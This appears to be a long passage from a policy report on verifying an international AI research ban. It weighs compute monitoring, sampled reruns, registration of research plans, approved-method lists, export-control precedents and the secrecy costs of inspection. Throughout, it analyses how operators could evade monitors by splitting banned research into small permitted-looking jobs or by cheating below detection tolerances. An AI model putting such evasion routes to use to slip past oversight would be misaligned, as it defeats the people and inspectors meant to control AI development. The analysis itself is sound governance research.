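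Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a stricter design. It would divide a data center into pods, each just big enough to run the largest permitted model, and cap each pod's outside connection at 125 megabytes a second. A router would send every incoming request to a random pod, so that an operator could not easily pass data from one particular pod to another. The company estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would then take at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long.

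The larger model would not fit in one pod during training, so it would have to be split across at least 16. Each token's intermediate results would then pass between pods 30 times, with about 8 kilobytes sent each time even after heavy compression. For the chips to run as fast as they could without the cap, each pod would have to receive almost 3 gigabytes a second, about 24 times what the cap allows. Random routing adds another factor of 16, because only about one pod in 16 holds the part of the model that needs the data. This brings the estimated slowdown to a factor of about 380.

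The number is a vendor's estimate for its own design, which nobody has built or attacked yet. An AI research tool generated the appendix that contains the calculation. The appendix gives a figure of about 140 if two unproven techniques work, and its summary gives only a lower bound of 100. Raising the cap tenfold would make all these figures ten times smaller. Even a 100-fold slowdown would rule out most frontier training, but the design targets only models larger than those the pods were built to run. Lucid Computing makes no claim about smaller models, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning within one pod.

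The pods would also have to run only inference. Engineers could no longer debug or fine-tune models on them, so permitted development would need other chips, and inspectors would have to find another way to monitor those.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

Inspectors can check a site's declarations more directly by repeating some of its work. They record the traffic to and from each server, use a separate cluster that both sides trust to run the declared model on a random sample of the inputs, and compare the outputs with the recorded ones.

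A small sample can be enough to catch cheating. If 5% of a site's outputs came from something other than the declared model, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them 99.4% of the time. But chips don't always produce the same output from the same input, so inspectors must tolerate some mismatches. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum post that reviews these methods, puts the tolerance of current prototypes at about 1%. Cheating below that level would be hard to tell apart from ordinary mismatches. Cankaya's method for reproducing outputs exactly could reduce the tolerance needed.

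Small errors in accounting for the chips' time also matter. If inspectors could account for 99% of the work at a site with 10,000 H100s, the other 1% would equal the output of 100 chips. In a year, those chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is three times the MIRI draft's limit on a single run. That is also enough for more than 300 runs of 10²² FLOP, the largest size the draft allows without approval.

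The post's author doubts that the current prototypes would slow training much, mainly because of reinforcement learning. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes the same complication but expects governments to be able to track frontier training for now. According to the post, inspectors would need at least one of three stronger measures: accounting for more than 95% of the computation, erasing the chips' memory every few minutes, or cutting the error in reruns below 0.01%. Nobody had demonstrated any of these when the post was written. In a later note, the author was more optimistic and expected some prototypes within months.

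### Training runs divided among cloud companies

An operator could also stay under a limit by splitting a large run among several accounts or cloud companies. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to breaking a large bank deposit into small ones that nobody has to report, and proposes a two-stage method for detecting it.

First, each cloud company checks every job against three thresholds, for the total number of operations, the number per second, and the traffic between machines. The company classes a job as training if it exceeds all three thresholds, and as possible training if it exceeds one or two. Seferis and Fist set the threshold for total operations at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ in the American executive order, to catch the pieces of a divided training run.

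The companies then pool their records, and software adds up each customer's suspicious jobs over every possible period. It combines jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged a lot of data. Twenty jobs of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP run in sequence would each be well below the reporting limit, but their total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would exceed it. A customer could stay below the speed threshold by training very slowly, but Seferis and Fist would set it so low that a frontier model would take three or four years to train and be out of date by then.

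Seferis and Fist argue that disguise can only add to what the instruments measure, because an operator can run extra work on top of a training run but can't reduce the operations or traffic that the training needs. This is a good argument about large runs, but they did no experiments. It assumes that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, that they verify who their customers are, and that they share records across borders. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that it also fails if the pieces of a run can train almost independently and exchange very little data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) likewise lists weaker detection among the risks of spreading training over many sites.

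They accept a high rate of false alarms on the grounds that only a handful of companies can afford frontier runs. That reasoning would not apply to the MIRI draft, whose limit is 10²⁴ FLOP. A single-job threshold at a hundredth of that limit would be 10²² FLOP. Many ordinary companies and universities could exceed it, so inspectors would have far more alarms to investigate.

### Same size, same readings

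All of these methods work best on questions about size, or about whether a chip is training a model. A ban on certain kinds of research raises a different question. The four jobs below show the difficulty of answering it, assuming the instruments work perfectly.

| Job | Status under Article VIII | What the instruments measure |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers' questions with an existing model | Permitted | Inference |
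| Fine-tuning a model for a customer-service product | Permitted | Training, 10²¹ FLOP |
| Testing a banned training method on a small model | Banned | Training, 10²¹ FLOP |
| An AI agent designing a banned training method | Banned | Inference |

The classifier would correctly report training for both the customer-service run and the banned test, so its report has a likelihood ratio of 1. The agent's work is even harder to pick out, because it needs no training. A better sensor would not help, because permitted and banned work differ in the method the code contains and in what the operator hopes to learn.

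Scher reaches a similar conclusion. He lists monitoring power draw, memory traffic and the customer's identity as a possible way to find restricted experiments, and thinks it could work if a treaty banned all new training. But he expects most realistic definitions of restricted research to be harder to enforce this way. Sarbakysh and Moskvin add that much of the industry's chip use goes to experiments, which may look different from both the production training and inference they tested.

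Measurement would still catch some disguises. If an operator declared a training run as customer service, inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing, because the difference between training and serving customers is the one distinction the instruments can detect. A limit on large runs would also make it illegal to use a banned method at scale, whatever the operator called the run.

Supporters can therefore answer that small experiments don't matter much as long as nobody can scale them up. That is true only if regulators keep lowering the limit as methods improve. Seferis and Fist, who cite the same threefold annual gain in efficiency as MIRI, want regulators to revise their thresholds regularly. Each cut would block more banned experiments, along with more of the fine-tuning and product work that the treaty was supposed to allow.

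## The view that operators should have to show what their work is for

A size limit lets small banned experiments through, and a monitor reading records has to infer a purpose that the operator already knows. Supporters of a third view would require operators to declare the purpose of their work in advance and support the declaration with evidence. Work without an acceptable declaration would be forbidden, even if nobody could show that it did harm.

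Inspectors would have less to prove if companies had to register the project behind each job. Without that rule, they could act against the company that tested a banned training method through three ordinary jobs only by showing that the jobs added up to banned research. If the company had to register, it could describe the test honestly and be refused, or it could lie. An unregistered job would be a violation in itself, and a false registration would be a signed statement that inspectors could compare with the code.

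Most proposals to make operators show what their AI research is for come from MIRI. The longest practical experience with such requirements comes from export control, where officials have spent decades dealing with goods that have both harmless and dangerous uses.

### Registering research plans

Scher proposes that organizations likely to do restricted research file their plans with the verification authorities before they start. Ethics boards already review research on human subjects this way, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for clinical trials. Both kinds of review are slow, but Scher thinks software could screen most AI plans quickly.

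He expects registration mainly to prevent restricted research from happening by accident. It might also leave violators without an excuse, because if banned research were found at a company that had to register its plans, either the authorities had misjudged a plan or the company had gone around the process, which would be a flagrant violation.

That leaves out a third explanation, which is that research changes direction. Clinical trials suggest how often this happens. Between 2015 and 2016, the COMPare project at Oxford checked 67 trial reports in five leading medical journals against the plans the researchers had filed, and found departures that needed correcting in 58. If honest AI teams strayed from their plans as often, inspectors would learn very little from a departure. Even if every disguised project strayed, a departure would be only about 1.15 times as likely in a disguised project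 as in an honest one (1 ÷ 0.87). Inspectors could learn more from departures if they made plans easy to amend, because honest teams would then have little reason to leave an old plan on file.

Scher cautions that the effects of research are hard to predict. For example, Google researchers introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper about machine translation and tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. The MIRI draft encourages research on specific applications, so an honest plan to build a faster translation system would probably have passed review, even though the result was one of the largest advances in the field.

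Scher also suggests that organizations regularly submit statements, signed by at least five employees in different divisions, that no restricted research is under way or planned. The proposal is modeled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law that requires chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their company's accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher considers the measure cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. Splitting a project would weaken it further, because employees who each knew only one piece could all sign in good faith.

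### Lists of approved methods

Article IV of the MIRI draft shifts the burden further onto operators. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would check that the code uses only techniques on an "AI Technique Whitelist" kept by the treaty's technical body. They could refuse a run if the operator did not give them enough access to its code and data. They could also approve some small changes in advance, and the operator would report any it made.

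The list would make inspection easier. Scher's proposed review of training code depends on software that can identify which unfamiliar methods matter to frontier AI. With a list, the software would only have to check whether a method is on it, and the operator would have to persuade the technical body to add any that is missing. Scher and colleagues would treat a novel method in a run of this size as evidence that someone had already done restricted research.

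The company with the three disguised jobs could not use its new method in a larger run without submitting code that contained the method. If it submitted different code and secretly ran the real version, inspectors who reran part of the job could notice the mismatch.

The draft does not say how specific each entry on the list would be. It defines the methods used to create frontier models broadly, including a model's architecture, the rules for adjusting its parameters, the selection and generation of data, and ways of dividing the work among chips. Engineers routinely adjust all of these. If each entry described one exact recipe, ordinary work would stop while operators waited for approval. If an entry covered a whole family of methods, a new method in that family might pass as an existing one.

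The list also applies only above 10²² FLOP. The draft's definition of a training run might narrow that gap, because it includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", in which engineers train many versions of a model to find the best settings. Inspectors could count such a search as one run and add up its operations. But the draft gives no test for when separate small runs belong to the same search, so an operator could declare them as unrelated.

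### Chips that run only approved models

An AI agent can design a training method without training anything, so a list of training methods would not cover its work. Scher therefore considers restricting which models the chips may run. A treaty could list approved models, list prohibited models, or set a general rule such as a maximum size. Scher leans toward a list of approved models, because nobody can reliably show that a model is unable to do restricted research.

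Under this rule, running an unlisted model would be a violation whatever the prompts were about. An operator that wanted to use a stronger model would have to record it under another model's name, and if the hardware could reliably report the model's fingerprint, the fingerprint would not match that name. Today's chips and software are mostly proprietary, which makes such reports hard to trust. The closest precedent Scher finds is the technology meant to stop people from copying films and music, which has a poor record.

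Deciding which models to approve would be even harder. Developers could keep AI research out of a model's training data, try to remove the knowledge afterward, train the model to refuse AI research tasks, or test whether it can do them. Scher says all of these methods have serious robustness problems. He also suggests limits on new models, such as capping code at 5% of the training data and requiring a low score on tests of AI research ability.

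The usefulness of the list depends on when an agreement begins. In 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that it was not obvious that running existing models could advance superintelligence much. In 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement took effect. A model that writes good software for customers would probably also help with research on training methods. The authorities would have to exclude it, which would be a great loss to honest users, or approve it and go back to reading what people did with it.

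### How export controls treat goods with two uses

American export law combines rules about what an item is with rules about what the buyer will do with it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a Commerce Control List that describes items by their technical properties. Since October 2023, the list has included AI chips with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more. An H100 scores 15,824. An exporter can check such a number without knowing anything about the customer.

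End-use controls depend instead on an item's purpose or recipient. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance* explains that Part 744 of the regulations can require a license even for items that are not on the control list. A seller may need no license to export an ordinary industrial pump to most customers, but needs one if it knows the pump will go into a chemical weapons plant. A treaty that limited only training operations would resemble the control list, while Article VIII's ban on research toward superintelligence is closer to an end-use control.

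Since a seller can't be sure what a buyer intends, the law also covers what the seller should have noticed. BIS's *Know your customer* says that if the details of a deal give an exporter reason to know that the sale may lead to a violation, the exporter must apply for a license even if it would not ordinarily need one. The bureau's longer guidance, in a supplement to Part 732, tells exporters to look first for "red flags", such as a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers or a customer who turns down routine installation or training. A list for companies that arrange shipping, in BIS's *Know Your Customer Resources*, adds payment by a company in a third country with no apparent connection to the deal.

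A red flag obliges the seller to ask about the purchase, though it does not prove a violation. A seller who avoids learning the answer cannot use ignorance as a defense. If the answers don't resolve the doubt, the seller should hold off or apply for a license. The inspectors of an AI treaty could use the same procedure. If a customer-service team tested ten variants of a training method on a model that no product used, inspectors could require the team to explain the work and supply evidence for the explanation, without accusing anyone.

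### Parts that are "specially designed"

A company could also try to export a controlled machine piece by piece. Many entries on the control list therefore cover parts "specially designed" for the listed item. The definition of that term, a two-step test, took effect in October 2013.

According to BIS's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool*, the first step covers any item whose development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. It also covers any part, component, accessory, attachment or software for use in or with a listed item. The second step excludes screws, washers and other minor parts such as nut plates, whatever they are attached to. It also excludes parts equivalent to ones already in use in uncontrolled products, and parts that a company developed for both controlled and uncontrolled products. The State Department's rules for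 military goods have a parallel definition in eCFR's *§ 120.41 Specially designed*.

The test suits the problem of split research in two ways. Whether a part is controlled depends on its relation to the whole, so a part can be controlled even if it does nothing dangerous by itself. And a company that claims to have developed a part for general use must support the claim with documents from the time of the development, such as design notes, marketing plans or contracts, or the part stays controlled. So the law already puts the burden of showing an innocent purpose on the developer.

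An attested log could provide such documents for research. An operator would record the hash of its research plan when a job started, so it could not later substitute a more innocent plan. Code for loading data would be like a screw, since every AI project needs it. Code that implemented a banned training method would be caught at the first step. The evaluation in the three-job example falls in between, and the written reason for running it would matter most. But an operator that planned ahead could write an innocent reason at the start.

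The test is also hard to apply. Steptoe, a law firm that advises exporters, writes that it is often unclear which properties make a product meet the criteria. Engineers can at least measure the performance that an export rule names, but nobody has a comparable measure of how far a small experiment advances AI. Disputes over research would probably be worse as a result.

### Orders split to fit an exception

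The regulations address splitting most directly in an exception for small sales. BIS lets exporters send some controlled goods to certain countries without a license if the order is below a dollar limit, which differs from one entry on the list to another. Section 740.3, as it stood in May 2024, forbids exporters and buyers from splitting or structuring orders to get under the limit. BIS last amended the section in 2008. For goods with a limit of $5,000, it would work like this:

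| What the buyer orders | Result under the exception |
|---|---|
| One order of $5,000, delivered in two shipments | Allowed |
| One order of $15,000, filed as three orders of $5,000 | Forbidden as splitting |
| Twelve separate orders of $5,000 in a year | Allowed, and reaches the yearly cap |
| A thirteenth order of $5,000 in the same year | Over the cap |
| Sixteen orders of $5,000 in a year, placed through two middlemen | Over the cap |

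To show that a buyer split one order into three, officials need evidence of what the buyer wanted. The yearly cap is easier to enforce because they only have to add up the value of the orders. For each buyer and type of goods, the cap is twelve times the limit on a single order, so a buyer who gets away with splitting can still obtain only $60,000 worth of the goods in a year. The cap applies to the final recipient even if the goods pass through middlemen, and exporters can't lower an item's value by subtracting the parts that need no license.

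The MIRI draft has a similar ban for hardware, under which states may not break up clusters of chips or rotate chips among sites to keep them below the monitoring threshold. But it has no yearly cap on small training runs. If the draft copied the export rule, an organization could do twelve unreported runs of 10²² FLOP, totaling 1.2 × 10²³, or about an eighth of the draft's limit for a single run. The cap would be easy to enforce from a complete log, but it would count every ordinary fine-tuning run, and a company with many products could use up its allowance in days.

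### A customer under another name

Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software and hardware, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls and to pay more than $140 million. The United States had put China's National University of Defense Technology on a list of restricted buyers in February 2015 because of its work on supercomputers thought to support simulations of nuclear explosions. According to the Justice Department, Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university under the alias Central South CAD Center.

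The Commerce Department subpoenaed the company's records in 2021. They included a 2015 email in which the subsidiary's head of sales told colleagues to use the cover name in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was too sensitive. The sales documents named a customer that was not on the list at the time, but this ordinary message among staff showed they knew the customer was the university.

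The case supports requiring declarations, because the false name and the email together were strong evidence against the company. It also shows that a false declaration can last for years. The sales went on for about five years, even though the law required the seller to ask who its customer was, and some of the people who should have asked already knew. The sales documents are like the job entries in an attested log, and the email is like messages that aren't part of any job. Inspectors would need a power like the subpoena to get those messages.

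### Access limited to verified users

AI companies also face the problem of judging a customer's purpose. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher and someone who wants to make a virus that escapes immunity might ask it in the same words. Wybitul argues that because users can invent their reasons, companies should rely on facts that are hard to fake, such as identity checks, institutional membership and official certificates.

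Wybitul's system would sort a model's answers into categories of risk. Basic knowledge would stay open to everyone, laboratory protocols for gene editing might need an identity check, and details about viral surfaces might need a biosafety certificate. The model would refuse borderline requests by default and show the user which check would unlock them. An attacker who split a harmful question into harmless-looking ones would then need real credentials to get the answers. Wybitul estimates that an identity check would cost less than $2 per user.

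Wybitul estimates that even a crude version that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. An existing safety filter wrongly refuses about 0.5%. He describes the system as a high-level proposal, and nobody has tested how well it sorts answers by risk. He concedes that some harmful knowledge may break down entirely into pieces that honest users also need.

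Verifying users would work less well for AI research than for pathogens. At an AI company, a large share of queries would concern code or training, and nearly every employee would hold the right credentials. Verification could keep a stranger from using a model for restricted research, but it would do little to stop an established company from hiding a banned project among its permitted work, since the company would pass every identity check.

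Even establishing who is behind a project is hard across borders. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing* (2026) describes how restricted Chinese companies can legally get American AI services through subsidiaries in Singapore. It also reports Anthropic's accusation that Alibaba used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, with nearly 29 million exchanges, to train its own models on Claude's answers. It recommends that AI companies find out who ultimately owns their customers and resellers, and that governments track individuals as well as firms. This suggests that a research treaty should attach the duty to register to the people and owners behind a project, so that changing the company name would not erase the project's record.

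### Laws that judge the pieces together

Outside export control, several laws allow officials to treat a set of innocent-looking acts as one. For example, American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code makes it a crime to break a larger sum into smaller ones to avoid the report. Each deposit would be legal on its own, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the money came from drugs or fraud.

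An AI treaty could likewise punish an operator for dividing a project to avoid registration, whether or not the project turned out to be banned. Inspectors would still have to show why the operator had divided it, and the history of the banking law is discouraging. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to prove that a defendant knew structuring was illegal, and Congress removed that requirement the same year. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed 278 structuring investigations and found that in 91% of them the money appeared to come from legal sources. Small businesses that take in cash make many deposits below $10,000, and the tax authorities had seized some of their accounts because of that pattern alone.

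The American rules on government secrets are closer to research because they deal with information. Section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts if together they reveal an additional connection that itself deserves secrecy and that the separate facts do not reveal. A treaty could similarly treat several permitted jobs as restricted research if their combined results reveal something that none of them reveals alone. That would settle whether the company with the three jobs had broken a rule, but it would not help anyone find the jobs. The classification rule does not address that problem, because the official normally already has the whole compilation.

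The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by their purpose. Toxic chemicals and the chemicals used to make them count as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and research on protection against toxic chemicals. Thiodiglycol is used in inks and dyes but can also be turned into mustard gas in one step. An ink factory may hold a reasonable stock, but a stock far larger than its ink requires would need another explanation.

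The Chemical Weapons Convention's test of type and quantity lets inspectors assess a purpose without relying on what the owner says. In AI research, inspectors could check whether the jobs fit the declared project. If a company declared that it was adapting one model for customer service, they could compare the number of runs, the size of the models and the tests with what similar products had required. They would need reliable figures for ordinary projects, and a small banned experiment might well stay within the normal range. Besides judging purpose, the convention lists the most worrying chemicals in three schedules and requires declarations above set quantities, so inspectors know where to look first.

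### Who would ask the questions

Outsiders help enforce export controls. A seller can refuse a suspicious buyer, and risks a penalty if it doesn't ask questions. The shipper, the bank and the customs officer each see part of the deal, and the goods have to cross a border where someone can stop them. But a company that runs research on its own chips orders the work, does it and labels it, so a duty to look for red flags would require the company to question itself.

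American export law already covers some cases in which nothing is shipped. Under the "deemed export" rule, which the MIRI draft cites as a precedent, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But the rule still involves someone who receives the technology, and two engineers of the same nationality at the same company can share a result without triggering it.

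A laboratory that rents its chips deals with a cloud company, which could ask about a job much as a seller asks about an order. For companies with their own data centers, a treaty would have to provide someone to ask, such as an embedded auditor with the right to demand explanations and interview the staff who ran a job. The auditor could not withhold a result the way a seller can withhold goods. By the time a suspicious set of jobs prompted a question, the company might already have the result, which would be small enough to explain in a conversation.

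Governments also have different incentives in the two cases. The US Commerce Department wants to catch a company that sends chip-design tools to a rival's military. A government that had signed a research treaty might prefer that its own leading AI company not be caught. The MIRI draft guards against this by requiring both American and Chinese inspectors to approve larger training runs, but this requirement does not cover runs below 10²² FLOP.

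## The view that catching disguise would cost too much

Embedded auditors, subpoenas and software that reads a laboratory's files would make disguised research easier to find, but they would also show outsiders how the laboratory works. Skeptics can accept that inspectors with enough access would catch a good deal of disguised research, but they doubt that rival governments would ever grant that access. Some also doubt that a free country should grant it.

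To expose the company that tested a banned training method through three ordinary jobs, inspectors would need its code, its results and probably the messages in which its staff compared them. By the time the inspectors could show that the method was banned, they would know how it worked and whether it was worth stealing. If they investigated a company that turned out to be innocent, they would still have seen its product plans.

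### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Two rivals that both limited their weapons could end up with the same balance of power for less money, yet they rarely agree to do it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that a state could remove the fear of secret cheating by letting its rival's inspectors look wherever they liked, but refuses because the inspectors would also learn things that would help the rival in a war or an arms race. They therefore find the usual explanation, fear of cheating, insufficient.

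In their model, one state might arm and another watches it. The first state stays honest if cheating costs it more than it gains. Leaving out a discount for the future, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here τ is the chance in a given period that the watcher notices an attempt to arm, λ is the chance in that period that the attempt succeeds, G is the gain from success, k is the cost of trying, and S is the value of the deal that the cheater would lose. The deal ends if the attempt succeeds, since everyone then sees the new weapons, or if it fails and the watcher notices. With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, the watcher needs at least a 44% chance of noticing to deter an attempt. If G rises to 100, the watcher needs at least 89%.

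The watched state will also allow only so much access, because past a certain level the watcher would learn enough to do better by breaking the deal and using what it knows. If the watched state can safely allow only enough access for a 40% chance of detection, and deterring cheating requires a 44% chance, no inspection scheme will satisfy both sides. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing the watcher could use against the watched state, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

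The model assumes that the watcher sometimes misses cheating but never mistakes honest conduct for it. This favors inspectors, because at a declared site permitted jobs would set off alarms too, and each alarm would be a reason to ask for more access.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and American officials mistook the obstruction for a sign of hidden weapons. Iraq had other reasons for secrecy. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. A laboratory that refused to open its files might likewise be hiding a banned project, a military contract, or just the fact that it had fallen behind. Britain wanted to hide a similar weakness between the world wars, when it opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because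 they would reveal how far its stocks of war material had dwindled.

A government that doesn't want a deal can use secrecy as an excuse. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* stresses that both sides have to be open to an agreement before enforcement becomes a concern. But some of Coe and Vaynman's evidence comes from private deliberations, including British cabinet papers and captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, where officials had less reason to pretend.

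### Technologies that are hard to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, sort 24 weapons technologies by two properties. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors see.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
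|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several agreements | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or limited inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear fuel: agreement with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, space technology since 1970: almost no agreements |

When the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviets kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. An evaluation of a new AI model is ambiguous in the same way, since it can be used to check a product for safety or to measure whether a banned training method worked.

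Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into that group, and think this will defeat attempts to control its military uses. This is a prediction, because their study covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them but not components such as microprocessors. The group also contains only five technologies, and they did the sorting themselves. They suggest that states regulate what others do with such a technology instead of who has it. But states would then react only after the damage was done, so this would be little use in a treaty meant to stop a dangerous system from being built.

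### Missile treaties and the Biological Weapons Convention

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is the best precedent for inspection that protects secrets. The missiles sat on mobile launchers that satellites could lose track of, so inspectors had to visit in person. Early in the talks the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would expose American secrets such as stealth technology and radar.

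The Americans then proposed to watch a single Soviet factory with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing details of the permitted ones. They knew the Soviets could still hide some violations. According to Coe and Vaynman, both sides came to see the risk to their secrets as mild, and they signed.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, still has no standing inspection system. Negotiations on a protocol that would have added one collapsed in 2001. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on AI verification in the magazine War on the Rocks, notes that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and that the plant around it may hold many trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley adds that the protocol also failed because of disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefense and export controls.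 The technology made those disputes harder to settle.

Instruments can recognize a very large training run, much as they can recognize a missile, but a small test of a banned training method is more like the fermenter because it gives the same readings as ordinary fine-tuning. The skeptics' case is therefore much stronger against Article VIII than against a limit on the size of training runs.

Vaynman and Volpe's account of the missile talks also suggests a way to make inspection easier. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for space flight and for war. By the early 1970s its military missiles were in silos and looked different from its space rockets. Vaynman and Volpe credit this change for the agreement reached then, while Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. If the separation mattered, an AI treaty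 could require something similar. Operators would serve customers at one site, do military work at another and do research at a third, and only the research site's logs would need close reading.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. This would protect military secrets, but it would stop companies from moving chips freely between kinds of work, and banned and permitted research would still share a site.

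### One cluster, many kinds of work

Today the same cluster of chips may serve customers, run evaluations, do research, and analyze intelligence for a government. Daley discusses a US–China agreement that is much milder than Article VIII. It would only require each country to declare training runs above a certain size and let the other monitor them. To check compliance even with this, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network layouts, and records of usage and traffic. From these it could learn how fast the other country can mobilize computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites support national security work.

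Bare confirmations of compliance would also reveal information. Daley notes that a series of them could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that patterns of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these with satellite images and information about hiring and publications, and reanalyze them years later with better software. Even a company with no banned project would worry about this.

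Daley thinks these problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts what it shares, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. The treaty's opponents in the rival country then use that uncertainty to demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. The talks on a nuclear test ban in 1963 stalled in this way. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. No measurement could settle which number was right, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

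Disguised research would give opponents of a treaty even more objections to raise. There are always more ways to divide a project, and a senator or a general could cite any of them as proof that nobody can verify the treaty. Daley expects some such objections to expose real flaws and others to be attempts to defeat the agreement.

### Surveillance and free speech

A research treaty would also put people under surveillance. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, though the figure ranges from thousands, if it includes only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, if it includes every software engineer. He considers monitoring their work devices, lie-detector tests, sting operations that try to recruit people for fake secret projects, and official review of papers before publication. He accepts that scientists have not shown lie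 detectors to be reliable for screening.

Scher concedes that bad actors could use such measures for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could harm permitted research by applying the rules badly. A government that can read a laboratory's messages to find banned experiments can also use them to find its critics. Scher notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people, so the problem may shrink as AI does more of the research, though people would still write many of the instructions that inspectors read.

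The US Constitution would limit some of this. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that a scheme to classify AI research and block its publication would be a "classic prior restraint", a government order forbidding speech before it happens. Courts presume such orders unconstitutional, so the government has to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

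The government failed to do so in 1971, when the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 it persuaded a district judge to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on it. In that case the government could point to the destruction nuclear weapons had already caused. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction from AI.

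They think the government could more easily defend a licensing system for training and releasing models. The system would need clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and the government would have to justify each refusal. Requiring companies to keep an attested log would probably be safer still, because it wouldn't stop anyone from saying anything. Article VIII's bans on publishing and teaching carry the greater legal risk. If courts struck them down, anyone could lawfully describe a banned training method in public, and inspectors would have to stop companies from using it.

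### Checks that report only a verdict

The main reply to the skeptics is that inspectors don't need to see the secrets. Coe and Vaynman themselves note that a trusted third party could examine everything and report only whether the state had complied, which would remove the trade-off, but they doubt that rivals would trust anyone that much. Scher's automated code review would give the job to software. Harack and colleagues propose a data center whose hardware and software both countries have inspected. An agreed program could examine a company's records there, and only its answer would leave the data center.

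Harack and colleagues assume a hard case, in which military and intelligence agencies use AI and a treaty might have to cover even those uses. They still conclude that states could verify rules on data-center computation after about five years of serious effort, though not today. But a rule about computation, such as a limit on operations, gives the program something definite to check, while Article VIII would require it to judge what a project was for. The data center could keep the files secret, but that would not make the judgment more accurate.

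Scher and Thiergart's classifier would be secret, which would make it hard to test disguises against. But the secrecy would also let the country that built it train it to flag whatever files its spies wanted to read. If both countries examined the classifier first, that risk would fall, but evasion would become easier.

Even if people read only the files that software flagged, a false alarm could expose an innocent project to a rival's experts. The multinational committee that Scher and Thiergart suggest would help only if its members kept what they saw confidential after returning home. Governments may also hesitate to escalate. For example, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have the right to request challenge inspections at short notice, but none has ever done so.

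| Proposal | What exists | What is only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Software that reports only violations | Commercial tools that look for bugs and security holes | A version that recognizes restricted research, and proof to a rival that it read everything |
| Monitoring of work devices | Common in companies and classified workplaces | Oversight by outside inspectors |
| Limits on what a check reveals | Tests on six narrow verification tasks | A test against a hostile government |
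| Neutral data center | A design | The facility and the special hardware it needs |
| Human review only after a flag | Practice inside some AI companies | Rules between rivals on who reads the flagged files |

The six tests are the most relevant because they measured how much information a check leaked and reduced it. Daley accepts the method but doesn't think the tests show it would hold up across a whole treaty. He wants each side to see what information the other collected and kept, and engineers from both countries to test candidate systems together before their governments take fixed positions. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban over two decades. Daley thinks an AI version would have to work in much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises.

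## How small the pieces of a prohibited project can be

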